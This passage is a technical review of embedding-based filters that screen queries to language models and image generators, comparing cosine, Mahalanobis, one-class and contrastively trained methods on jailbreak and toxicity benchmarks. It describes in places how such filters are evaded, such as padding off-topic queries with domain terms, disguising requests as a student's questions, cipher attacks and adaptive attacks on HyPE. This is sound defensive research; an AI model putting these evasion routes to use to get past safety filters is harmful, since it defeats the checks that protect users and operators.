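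The correction does not help an encoder tell risky queries from safe ones. It applies the same linear function to every cosine, so the order of the queries and the AUROC stay the same. It also does not account for how widely the cosines of random pairs vary. Their standard deviation was 0.109 with Sentence-BERT and 0.043 with ST5-Base. A cosine of 0.80 is 6.5 standard deviations above the mean for Sentence-BERT and 1.8 for ST5-Base.

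The spread of cosines between random pairs matters a lot to a nearest-example filter, because the filter takes the highest of thousands of cosines. If these cosines roughly follow a bell curve with ST5-Base, about 3% of them exceed 0.80. A query unrelated to a codebook of 10,000 prompts would then score above 0.80 against about 300 of them. The cutoff therefore also has to rise with the size of the reference set, and the safest way to set it is to run the whole filter on safe queries and look at the scores.

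The cutoff changes with the data, even for a single encoder. With BGE-M3, a 1% false alarm rate required a cutoff of 0.679 on the second collection but about 0.805 on both JailbreakBench and Aegis.

### Mahalanobis distance

In the burglary example, the stored questions range widely over kinds of building, so an unusual building is weak evidence that a query is about something else. An unusual purpose is much stronger evidence. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account by dividing by the spread of the examples in each direction. The covariance matrix in the example, and its inverse, are

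S = [4, 0; 0, 0.25], S⁻¹ = [0.25, 0; 0, 4]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The two queries at ordinary distance 2 from the mean then come out as

- (2, 0): √(0.25 × 2² + 4 × 0²) = √1 = 1
- (0, 2): √(0.25 × 0² + 4 × 2²) = √16 = 4

These distances are in standard deviations. The standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, so the first query is one standard deviation away and the second is four. When the examples spread along a slanted line, the off-diagonal entries of S account for the slant.

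Mahalanobis distance is the same as ordinary distance after "whitening" the embeddings, which means subtracting the mean and rescaling so that the examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. Subtracting the mean also removes the shared direction that inflates cosine similarities in an anisotropic encoder.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies the measure to prompts. It represents each prompt as the average of its token vectors from the second-to-last layer of the safety classifier. It computes one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts, with a single covariance matrix for both, and uses the distance to the nearer mean. A prompt far from both means counts as unfamiliar, which is not the same as risky.

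The main difficulty with this measure is how much data it needs, and sharing one matrix reduces that amount. The matrix is symmetric, so with d dimensions it has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries to estimate. That is 3 entries in the example but 295,296 for an encoder with 768 dimensions. With 768 examples or fewer, the variance is always 0 in some direction, and the formula would have to divide by it.

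A larger reference set can still give a poor estimate. Suppose the four burglary questions happened to have almost the same purpose, so that the measured variance was 0.01 instead of 0.25. The query at (0, 2) would then be 2/0.1 = 20 standard deviations away instead of 4, and so would many harmful requests with a slightly different aim. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a plain round shape:

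S′ = (1 − λ)S + λvI

Here v is the average variance over all dimensions, I is the identity matrix (1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere) and λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the small variance of 0.01 becomes 0.21 and the distance falls from 20 to 4.4, close to the correct value. The distance of (2, 0) hardly changes. At λ = 1, the measure is again ordinary distance to the mean, up to a constant factor. A cruder remedy is to keep only the diagonal of S. This needs only one variance per dimension but ignores correlations between dimensions.

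Shrinkage doesn't help when a region consists of several separate groups. Mahalanobis distance measures from one centre, so it gives the empty point (0, 0) a distance of 0, just as plain distance to the mean does. A separate covariance matrix for each group would fix that but leave fewer examples for each estimate. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) fitted an ellipsoid around each reference example, using its neighbours. The ellipsoids became so elongated that the distances were unstable, and detection fell almost to chance.

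### Concentration of distances

All four measures add up differences over every dimension, which causes trouble when there are many dimensions. Suppose the embeddings have d independent dimensions, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The squared distance of an embedding from the mean is then a sum of d squared numbers, with a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). In two dimensions, the squared distance is 2, give or take 2, so some embeddings are close to the mean and others are several times further away. In 1,024 dimensions, it is 1,024, give or take 45, so the distance itself is about 32 for nearly every text, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

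Ganguly and colleagues checked this prediction on 10,000 ordinary instructions, each embedded as a vector of 1,024 numbers. The distances followed the theoretical curve closely. The embeddings form a thin shell around the mean, with almost none near the mean itself.

A risky query can lie within the shell and so look ordinary. Suppose a query is typical in 1,023 dimensions but lies five standard deviations from the mean in the one that reflects, say, interest in explosives. That dimension adds about 25 to the squared distance, which would be easy to notice in two dimensions but is well within the usual variation of 45 in 1,024. Whitening doesn't help, because the dimensions in this calculation already have equal variance.

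One response is to measure distance in fewer dimensions. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) built filters that decide whether a question falls within the subject of a chatbot's document collection. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of embeddings varies most, and kept the directions that best separated relevant from irrelevant questions. Their simplest rule draws a ball around the new question and takes a majority vote among the labelled questions inside it. If the ball is empty, the question counts as irrelevant. With an average of 13 dimensions, the rule classified 98.5% of questions correctly for a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines, compared with 97.6% for a nearest-neighbour method that used all 768 dimensions. But it was about 5 points worse on two public question collections. The choice of directions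 also depends on labelled examples of what the filter should reject, and a new kind of irrelevant question may differ from relevant ones along a direction the developer discarded.

Distance can also be measured on features extracted from a model's hidden states. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) extracts them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features of which only a few are active, for some models about 100 out of 16,384. Similar texts tend to share active features, so the distance can ignore most of the list. One of the paper's methods groups safe texts with k-means and measures the distance to the nearest group mean, counting only the features that are active most often. Its AUROC was 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, against 0.91 for Mahalanobis distance, and 0.90 against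 0.84 on GPT-oss-20B. On Gemma 4, Mahalanobis distance did better, with 0.90 against 0.86. Mahalanobis distance thus worked fairly well in thousands of dimensions, which suggests that real hidden states are much less spread out than the independent dimensions in the calculation.

### Nearest neighbours or Mahalanobis distance

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also compared the two more elaborate measures on the same encoder, using all 768 dimensions. The filter had to accept questions on the chatbot's subject and reject the rest. The table shows the share of its decisions that were correct.

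| Test questions | Mahalanobis | 3 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| Substance use | 80.0% | 97.6% |
| StackExchange | 94.5% | 95.8% |
| MS MARCO web searches | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| COVID-19, with attacks written by a language model | 94.4% | 74.3% |
| COVID-19, with messages from 4chan users | 76.1% | 70.6% |
| Substance use, with attacks written by a language model | 66.2% | 77.1% |

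Neither measure always performs better. The substance-use questions cover legal and illegal drugs, mental health, treatment and recovery. A single ellipsoid probably fits this mixture poorly, while neighbours can capture each part of it. Vaccine questions are narrower, so one centre may be enough. Mahalanobis distance's lead on the 4chan messages may mean little, because three other methods scored exactly 76.6% on that test, the score a filter would get by rejecting every message if about three-quarters were off-topic.

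Both methods are fast enough that speed need not decide between them. Mahalanobis distance took 684 microseconds per query and the nearest-neighbour method took 27, while Reflex-Guard takes 37.6 milliseconds to process a whole query. The nearest-neighbour method slows down as the reference set grows, whereas the time for Mahalanobis distance depends only on the number of dimensions.

Ganguly and colleagues also got mixed results on toxic text. In one demonstration, they measured how far 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts lay from the centre of the safe ones. Taking the spread into account raised the AUROC from 0.73 with ordinary distance to 0.94 with Mahalanobis distance. In their main tests, which used a broader mix of safe prompts and six collections of toxic text, Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.62 to 0.73, while nearest neighbours scored 0.77 to 0.84. Catching 95% of the toxic texts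 with either measure meant flagging more than 80% of the safe ones.

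## Flagging queries that lie far from ordinary safe use

A developer can collect ordinary safe queries instead of risky ones and flag any query that lies far from them. Researchers call this one-class detection because the filter learns only from safe examples. The distance measures are the same as before, but the filter now flags a query for a large distance rather than a small one.

Checking whether a query looks like ordinary safe use appeals to developers because they can't predict what attackers will try. A filter built from known attacks may miss a new kind, so someone has to keep adding new attacks to the reference set. Ganguly and colleagues call this a game of cat and mouse and propose comparing queries with typical safe use instead. Safe examples are also much easier to find than examples of attacks.

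Flagging queries that lie far from ordinary safe ones works only under three conditions. Safe queries must lie close enough together that a boundary around them leaves most of the space outside. Harmful queries must fall outside that boundary. Most queries outside it must also be harmful, or the filter will block people for asking about something unusual. Suppose the reference set consists of everyday questions about cooking, travel and home repairs. A harmless question about Old Norse grammar may lie far from all of them, while "How do I open a locked front door without a key?" may lie close to the home repair questions even if the person asking plans a burglary.

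### How Trust The Typical scores a query

*Trust The Typical*, by Ganguly and colleagues, introduces a filter called T3 that embeds each text with three encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2). Around each safe reference example, T3 draws a ball that just reaches the example's k-th nearest neighbour among the other safe examples, so the balls are smaller where safe examples are closer together. It also draws a ball around each query, reaching to the query's k-th nearest neighbour among the other queries in the same batch. It then computes four features for each encoder, including two called precision and recall, which don't have their usual meanings.

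| Feature | Value for a query |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the query lies in at least one safe example's ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | number of safe examples' balls that contain the query, divided by k times the number of safe examples |
| Recall | share of safe examples that lie in the query's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if the query's own ball contains at least one safe example, otherwise 0 |

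Three encoders with four features each give 12 numbers per query. The last step is to fit a density model to the numbers from only safe texts. Ganguly and colleagues tried a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of bell curves, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the safe points. A query gets a high score if its 12 numbers would be unusual for a safe text.

In a one-dimensional example with k = 1, the safe examples lie at 0, 1 and 3, so their balls have radii of 1, 1 and 2. A batch contains queries at 1.5, 8 and 9. The query at 1.5 lies in the balls around 1 and 3, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/3. The nearest other query is 6.5 away, so its own ball contains all three safe examples, and its recall and coverage are both 1. The query at 8 lies in no safe ball. Its own ball has a radius of 1, the distance to the query at 9, and contains no safe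 example, so all four features are 0.

If a query at 0.5 replaces the one at 9, the query at 8 itself stays the same, but its nearest other query is now at 1.5, so its ball grows to include the safe example at 3. Its recall rises to 1/3 and its coverage to 1. A risky query therefore looks more unusual when the batch contains others like it. A test batch may hold hundreds of harmful texts from one collection, whereas a risky query in ordinary traffic will usually arrive among safe ones.

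### Strong results on toxic text, weak ones on harmful requests

T3's best-known result is an FPR@95 of 2.0% on OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets. This probably means that 2% of the offensive texts pass when the filter accepts 95% of safe ones. The paper gives the usual definition, the share of safe texts flagged when the filter catches 95% of harmful ones, but its figures don't seem to fit it. In a test with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, FPR@95 is 4.35%, which is 2 of the 46 attacks but matches no whole number of the 250 safe prompts. In another, 22.17% is 133 of 600 toxic prompts but no whole number of 1,500 safe ones. The paper's FPR@95 figures for plain Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, which are above 80% on toxic text, should be read the same way.

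The table shows T3's results on that reading. Each range covers the two density models.

| Harmful texts | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive tweets | 0.99 | 2–3% |
| Davidson, hate speech | 0.99 | 4% |
| Civil Comments, toxic comments | 0.92–0.97 | 17–21% |
| AdvBench, harmful instructions | 0.96–0.97 | 16–17% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76–0.86 | 45–54% |
| HarmBench | 0.76–0.81 | 59–67% |
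| BeaverTails | 0.61–0.73 | 78–88% |
| XSTest | 0.58–0.68 | 81–88% |

T3 did much better than most other filters on toxic text. Google's Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer, missed 52% on OffensEval, but it missed only 14% on Civil Comments, slightly better than T3. Except on AdvBench, T3 did much worse on harmful requests, which, unlike insults, often look like instructions to an assistant.

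T3 did little better than guessing at separating XSTest prompts from general ones. According to the paper's appendix, the safe examples for this test came from the same general mix as in the toxicity tests: Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and hh-rlhf, four collections of instructions and conversations. This task is easier than telling harmful questions from the harmless but dangerous-sounding ones XSTest is best known for, and the low score does not measure how well T3 can do that.

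Plain Mahalanobis distance had done well in the demonstration on toxic text, but it failed on these requests, with an AUROC of 0.23 on XSTest, 0.25 on BeaverTails and 0.27 on AdvBench. A score below 0.5 means that harmful prompts usually lay closer to the safe centre than safe prompts did, so flagging the most distant queries would have been worse than flagging at random. One possible reason is that a short, plainly worded harmful request is a typical instruction in every respect except its purpose. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) reports that unsafe responses can also be more similar to the mean of safe responses than safe ones are.

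### Harm or a change of source

In most of these tests, the safe and harmful texts came from different collections, so they differed in length, tone, subject and origin as well as harmfulness. T3 can use any of these differences. For example, its AUROC was above 0.99 on harmful prompts about computer code and human resources, but the safe texts were again the general mix. A filter that recognised only whether a prompt was about workplace policy could also have scored well on the human resources prompts.

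The same doubt applies to the test with 46 attacks from HILL, a method that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions. T3 separated these attacks from Dolly prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that the harmful intent still shows in unusual phrasing. But because the attacks all come from one rewriting method, T3 may instead be detecting that method's style, and an ordinary student's questions might look just as unusual.

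Tests that draw safe and harmful examples from the same source show better what T3 detects. In hh-rlhf, people chose the better of two answers to the same prompt. When Ganguly and colleagues treated the chosen answers as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, no method did much better than guessing. This is an extreme test, because the two answers may differ by a single word. Ganguly and colleagues also attribute the result to the chosen answers, some of which contain lists of profanities. Yet their appendix lists hh-rlhf as one of the four collections that make up the safe data, while in the main text they name only the other three and say the safe data contain nothing toxic.

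T3's results on OR-Bench are more encouraging. The benchmark contains safe prompts that models often refuse by mistake, as well as toxic prompts. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 and missed 22% to 25% of the toxic prompts. Llama Guard 3 had a lower AUROC, 0.89, but missed only 15%. Because the safe and toxic prompts came from the same benchmark, this is the best evidence that T3 can detect more than a change of source. However, Ganguly and colleagues got this result by fitting T3 to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. A developer would need a similar stock of borderline but harmless queries, and general instruction data contain few of them.

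Two further checks suggest that T3's lowest error rates would be hard to repeat in practice. Recall and coverage are features that depend on the rest of the batch, and when Ganguly and colleagues dropped them, the share of harmful texts missed on four collections rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. When they used an embedding model with 4 billion parameters, the one-class support vector machine missed 41% of OffensEval instead of 2%.

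Unusual queries are not necessarily risky. When Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as the safe set, nearly every method they tried could separate those problems from texts about philosophy, literature or cooking. A filter like this would suit a mathematics tutor, but a general assistant using it would refuse harmless questions about cooking.

T3 adds little delay. Ganguly and colleagues built it into vLLM, a program for serving language models, and had it check each answer every 20 tokens during generation. Answering 500 prompts took 6.44 seconds with T3 and 6.34 without it, and answering 5,000 took 40.3 seconds instead of 38.0, an increase of 6%. They used a model with only 125 million parameters, fewer than T3's own encoders have, because fast generation puts more load on the filter. When T3 checked finished answers instead, a batch of 32 took 60 to 85 milliseconds, compared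 with 2.7 seconds for Llama Guard.

### HyPE: a ball in hyperbolic space

*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) applies one-class detection to prompts for image generators and image search. Its filter, HyPE, encloses safe prompts in a ball in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of branches in a tree can also grow exponentially with depth, so this space suits texts that form a hierarchy from general to specific.

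Each embedding has an extra coordinate, x₀, which the others determine:

x₀ = √(1/K + x₁² + … + xₙ²)

where K sets how strongly the space curves. The distance from the centre is

d = (1/√K) × arccosh(√K × x₀)

and HyPE flags a prompt if d is greater than a radius R. The function arccosh rises steadily, so d depends only on x₀, and x₀ depends only on the length of the vector (x₁, …, xₙ). With K = 1, a vector of length 1 lies 0.88 from the centre and one of length 3 lies 1.82 away. For all its unfamiliar geometry, the rule is a limit on the length of an ordinary vector.

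The radius is the only thing HyPE learns. Given n safe training prompts at distances d₁ to dₙ, it minimises

½R² + (1/(nν)) × Σ max(0, dᵢ − R)

The first part pulls the boundary inwards, and the second adds a penalty for each safe prompt outside it. The derivative with respect to R is R − s/ν, where s is the share of safe training prompts outside the boundary, so s equals νR at the minimum. Maljkovic and colleagues set ν to 0.0325. If R were 1, about 3% of the safe training prompts would lie outside.

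HyPE had an F1 of 0.98 on ViSU, a collection of 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with similar content. It also accepted 99% of ordinary image captions. It was less reliable on some other collections. About a third of its flags were wrong on one set of paired prompts, and it caught only 66% of the prompts in a set of sexual and violent ones.

A limit on length can work only if the encoder gives harmful prompts longer vectors. HyPE's encoder, HySAC, was trained on pairs of safe and unsafe texts and images, so HyPE depends on harmful examples even though its last step uses none. Maljkovic and colleagues also chose ν by testing on harmful prompts. When they fitted an ordinary ball to embeddings from CLIP, a standard encoder for images and text, F1 on ViSU fell to 0.66. Half the prompts in that test are harmful, so flagging every prompt would score 0.67. CLIP differs from HySAC in both geometry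 and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of hyperbolic space.

Maljkovic and colleagues also attacked HyPE with full knowledge of its encoder and boundary. As they put more weight on evading it, its detection rate fell from 99% to 12%, but by then many of the altered prompts had lost much of their harmful meaning.

### LatentBiopsy: the angle from a safe direction

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, used just 200 safe prompts. The method, LatentBiopsy, takes the last token's hidden state for each of 200 instructions from Alpaca and finds the direction c along which these states vary most. For a new query with hidden state h, it computes the angle

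θ = arccos((h · c) / ‖h‖)

where c has length 1. If the safe prompts' angles have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score rises with ((θ − μ)/σ)². An unusually small angle therefore counts against a query as much as an unusually large one.

The results for two small models show why this matters. Angles are in radians, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Safe prompts | Harmful prompts | Harmful mean, in safe standard deviations |
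|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, base version | 1.16 (0.27) | 1.81 (0.03) | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base version | 1.82 (0.19) | 1.36 (0.03) | −2.5 |

In Qwen2.5, harmful prompts lie closer to the safe direction than safe prompts do. A filter that flagged only prompts at large angles from that direction would miss nearly all the harmful ones. Llorente-Saguer has no explanation for the reversal.

In both models, the harmful prompts are also far less spread out than the safe ones. One-class detection assumes the reverse, but this result may be specific to the data. All the harmful prompts came from AdvBench, and Llorente-Saguer thinks the most likely cause is that they share a narrow sentence template.

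Across six versions of the two models, AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.96. It hardly changed when the model's ability to refuse had been removed, which suggests that a filter could still work after someone undoes a model's safety training. Despite the high AUROC, the paper's precision figures imply that catching 90% of harmful prompts meant flagging 7% to 13% of safe ones. A stricter limit on false alarms can mean missing many more harmful prompts. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports a classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

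LatentBiopsy perfectly separated AdvBench's harmful prompts from 250 harmless XSTest prompts that sound dangerous. However, AdvBench consists mostly of commands and XSTest mostly of questions, and the last token's hidden state could easily reflect that difference rather than harmfulness. Llorente-Saguer did not include XSTest's own harmful prompts, which would have been a fairer comparison. The experiments also did not cover models from other companies or attacks designed to produce an ordinary angle.

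### Filters that admit only a product's own subject

One-class detection is easier when a product serves a single purpose, because the developer wants to decline every off-topic query, risky or not. For example, a chatbot about vaccines can decline a question about cooking without anyone having to decide whether the question is dangerous.

In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026) built such a filter for a Japanese system that answers questions about export controls. They wanted to stop people from using the system's language model for other purposes at the operator's expense. They had 86 genuine questions, such as "What kind of satellites are regulated?", and added 86 off-topic ones.

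Rzepka and colleagues compared two rules. The centroid rule refuses a query if its cosine similarity to the mean of the genuine questions is below a cutoff. The other rule is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates genuine from off-topic questions with a flat boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. The centroid rule also partly depends on the off-topic questions, because the researchers chose the cutoff that classified all 172 questions most accurately.

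Each simulated attack puts one to five random export-control terms in front of an off-topic query. The table shows the share of 336 such queries that each rule refused.

| Encoder | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | SVM, 1 term | SVM, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |
| BGE-M3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |
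| Japanese BERT | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
| Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |

Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid rule resists this attack better. They argue that extra terms dilute a query and push it away from the tight centre of the subject, whereas the same terms pull it across the SVM's boundary. The table supports this for only one encoder. With the other four, the SVM refused more queries at both one term and five. The two rules are also more alike than the researchers imply, because once embeddings have length 1, a cosine cutoff is also a flat boundary, in a different place.

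Even the near-perfect result with the first encoder is hard to interpret, because all 86 genuine questions had gone into building the filter, leaving none for the test. A rule that refused every query would score 100%, and a rule with too strict a cutoff could come close. A test with 34 off-topic English queries has the same problem. The centroid rule refused all of them with Japanese BERT, but an encoder trained on Japanese might place any English text far from the Japanese examples, including a genuine question about satellites.

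A filter can also work from a description of the product instead of examples. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, compared each query with the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions for what the model should do. This lets a developer set up the filter before the product has any users. For training and test data, the researchers had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and queries, some on-topic and some off-topic.

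Cosine similarity between the system prompt and the user's query gave an AUROC of 0.89 on about 17,000 test pairs. At the chosen cutoff, 97% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 42% of off-topic queries. A relevant question may share few ideas with a general system prompt such as "You are a healthcare policy assistant", so low similarity is weak evidence that a query is off-topic. Chua and colleagues also trained two small models on generated pairs. The model that embedded the two texts separately caught 95% of off-topic queries, and the one that processed them together caught 99%. For both models, 99% of flags were correct. The test pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs, which probably raised both models' scores.

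These models also flagged many harmful requests, although they had not learned about harm as such. Chua and colleagues paired the requests in HarmBench with random system prompts, and the model that produced separate embeddings for the two texts flagged 99% of the requests. It flagged 86% of a collection of harmful prompts specific to Singapore. A request for bomb-making instructions is off-topic for almost any product, so random pairing makes it easy to detect. Detection would be much harder if the request matched the product's subject, as when someone asks an export-control assistant how to disguise a shipment of restricted parts.

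The method also depends on the product having a defined subject. Chua and colleagues note that "off-topic" means little when the system prompt tells a model to chat about anything, and they leave such open-ended products to future research.

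## Training an encoder to separate risky from safe queries

Most encoders group texts by subject, so a request for help with a crime can lie close to a harmless question about the same subject. Developers can change this by further training the encoder, using a contrastive objective, on queries labelled risky or safe. This should place risky queries close together and far from safe ones, regardless of subject.

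### Why encoders group texts by subject

This grouping comes from how encoders are trained. Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, a widely used encoder, was trained on about 1.17 billion pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, according to its documentation page. For each text, the model had to pick the true partner from a set of otherwise randomly chosen texts. Nearly all the wrong candidates are about a different subject, so recognising the subject is usually enough, and the encoder seldom has to detect what the writer wants.

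In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used this same encoder to compare "Global warming is real" with two other sentences. Its cosine similarity was 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real", which agrees with it. They then trained the encoder on 248,000 triples. Each triple had a sentence, a more cautious version to pull closer to it and a negated version to push away. After training, the similarity to the hoax sentence fell to 0.39, and the similarity to the agreeing sentence rose to 0.85.

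Training an encoder to make one distinction can weaken its ability to make others. After this training, the encoder's average score on general clustering tasks fell from 43.7 to 36.9, and its score on retrieval tasks, which involve finding relevant documents, fell from 43.1 to 35.8. Its classification score rose from 65.1 to 69.7.

### Two losses and one small batch

Training adjusts the encoder to reduce a number called the loss, which it computes on one small batch of texts at a time. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced a loss for images that also works for text. For a text i, let P(i) be the other texts in the batch with the same label. If every embedding z has length 1, the loss for i is

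L(i) = −(1/|P(i)|) × Σ log[ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) ]

The outer sum runs over every p in P(i), and the inner sum over every text a in the batch except i. The fraction is p's share of the total similarity to i, and the loss falls as that share rises. The temperature τ is positive, and lowering it gives the closest texts more weight.

Suppose a batch contains four queries:

- A (risky): How can I pick my neighbour's lock while she is away?
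- B (risky): How do I empty a stranger's bank account?
- C (safe): Which front-door lock is hardest to pick?
- D (safe): What is the capital of Peru?

An encoder that groups by subject might give A a cosine of 0.3 with B, 0.8 with C and 0.1 with D. With τ = 0.5, the three exponentials are 1.82, 4.95 and 1.22, which sum to 8.00. B's share is 1.82/8.00 = 0.228, C's is 0.62 and D's is 0.15. A's loss is therefore −log 0.228 = 1.48. (All logarithms here are natural.)

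The same shares determine how A's embedding moves. Apart from a common factor of 1/τ, training pulls A towards B with a weight of 1 − 0.228 = 0.77, and pushes it away from C with a weight of 0.62 and from D with a weight of 0.15. C, the safe question about locks, has about four times as much effect as D, the one about Peru, because it starts much closer to A.

The CoSENT loss compares pairs of texts. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, write it as

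L = log( 1 + Σ exp(λ(sₙ − sₚ)) )

where sₚ is the cosine of a pair with the same label, sₙ is the cosine of a pair with different labels, and the sum covers every combination of the two. The number λ plays the part of 1/τ. The loss approaches zero when every same-label pair has a clearly higher cosine than every different-label pair.

The batch has two same-label pairs and four different-label pairs, which makes eight combinations of one pair from each group. With λ = 2 and the cosines below, the exponentials for these combinations add up to 12.15, so the loss is log(1 + 12.15) = 2.58. The weights show how strongly the loss acts on each pair.

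| Pair | Labels | Cosine | Effect of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C (neighbour's lock, front-door lock) | different | 0.8 | pushes apart | 0.51 |
| B and C (bank account, front-door lock) | different | 0.2 | pushes apart | 0.16 |
| A and D (neighbour's lock, Peru) | different | 0.1 | pushes apart | 0.13 |
| B and D (bank account, Peru) | different | 0.1 | pushes apart | 0.13 |
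| A and B (neighbour's lock, bank account) | same | 0.3 | pulls together | 0.37 |
| C and D (front-door lock, Peru) | same | 0.1 | pulls together | 0.55 |

Training pushes the burglar's question and the lock buyer's apart most strongly, which is what a developer would want. It pulls the lock buyer's question most strongly towards the one about Peru, though the two have only the label "safe" in common.

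### Which safe queries to train on

Texts that the loss pushes away are called negatives, and a negative that starts out close is a hard negative. The safe lock question is a hard negative for A. At a temperature of 0.07, a more typical setting than 0.5, A's loss is 7.1 with that question in the batch and 0.06 without it. When the only safe text is about Peru, the encoder already separates it from the burglary question and has almost nothing left to learn. Adding the safe lock question forces the encoder to use whatever distinguishes that question from the burglary question.

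The same weighting makes labelling errors more harmful. If someone labels a burglary query "safe" by mistake, it will probably lie close to burglary queries labelled "risky", and the loss will push hardest to separate them.

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) built Latent Guard, an early filter that used hard negatives, to screen prompts to image generators. They began with 578 harmful concepts, such as "murder". For each one, a language model wrote unsafe prompts, such as "a man gets murdered", and then rewrote each prompt without the harmful concept, as in "a man gets kissed". The two prompts share a subject and a sentence structure, so the encoder can tell them apart only by whether the harmful concept is present.

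Latent Guard leaves the image generator's text encoder unchanged and trains a small layer on top of it. The loss pulls the embedding of an unsafe prompt towards that of its concept, and pushes the concept's embedding away from those of the paired safe prompt, the other safe prompts in the batch and unsafe prompts about other concepts. The filter blocks a prompt if its embedding is close enough to that of any concept on a list, which a developer can edit without retraining.

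Liu and colleagues also trained a version without safe prompts. The table gives AUROC on three kinds of test prompt.

| Unsafe test prompts | Full training | Without safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the concept itself | 0.985 | 0.922 |
| Contain a synonym | 0.914 | 0.607 |
| Contain text optimised to evade filters | 0.908 | 0.587 |

When trained without safe prompts, the filter could still recognise a word from its list, but it did little better than chance when the word changed. But the experiment removed the paired and unrelated prompts together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the pairing.

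*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a way to produce such pairs at scale. Its classifier generates a written verdict instead of comparing embeddings, but the same data could train an encoder. For each narrow kind of harm, the policy lists the vocabulary that harmful and legitimate requests share, and the legitimate uses most easily confused with that harm. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the legitimate uses include fire investigation. A language model then writes a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart in a single step. Of the dataset's 1.26 million records, 48% are harmless prompts close to a particular harm, 35% are harmful prompts, and 17% are everyday harmless prompts, which prevent the classifier from also flagging ordinary requests unrelated to any harm.

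### JDPI: from binary labels to prototypes

Qiu and Li's filter, JDPI, needs only one label per text, harmful or benign. It fine-tunes the all-mpnet-base-v2 encoder with the CoSENT loss on about 16,000 pairs. Two harmful texts count as a same-label pair even if their subjects differ, and so do two benign texts. K-means then clusters the harmful and benign examples separately, into 4 to 12 clusters each, and the mean of each cluster becomes a prototype.

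JDPI measures a new text's cosine distance to the nearest harmful prototype and to the nearest benign one. A two-class softmax turns the two distances into a score between 0 and 1, and the filter flags the text if the score reaches a threshold chosen on separate labelled data.

Qiu and Li trained and tested JDPI separately on four collections. WildGuardMix contains plain and disguised prompts, and WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. BeaverTails contains questions with answers, and its labels depend on the answer, so it tests more than query filtering. The attacks in TomGibbs hide words with substitution ciphers. They compared JDPI with a logistic regression on embeddings from the same trained encoder. The table gives accuracy.

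| Collection | JDPI, original encoder | JDPI, trained encoder | Classifier, trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 79.3% | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 78.7% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| BeaverTails | 71.3% | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| TomGibbs | 71.8% | 89.7% | 95.3% |

Training the encoder added between 9.1 and 18.0 points to JDPI's accuracy. It added less to the classifier's, between 3.8 and 12.6 points, probably because the classifier could already give more weight to the useful dimensions of the original encoder.

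After training, the prototypes and the classifier performed almost equally well on the first two collections. The classifier's lead of nearly 6 points on TomGibbs may be mostly due to the choice of thresholds, because JDPI's AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.964 against 0.958. Qiu and Li also gave the classifier extra inputs, including the distance to each harmful cluster. These changed its accuracy by less than 0.3 points on the first three collections, so the trained embeddings already contained most of the useful information in those distances.

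Qiu and Li say JDPI has the advantage of needing 66% to 75% fewer labelled examples than the classifier. On WildGuardMix, JDPI used 15,846 examples, while the classifier used those and another 36,000. But they didn't test a classifier trained only on JDPI's examples, which might have done just as well.

#### Results on other collections

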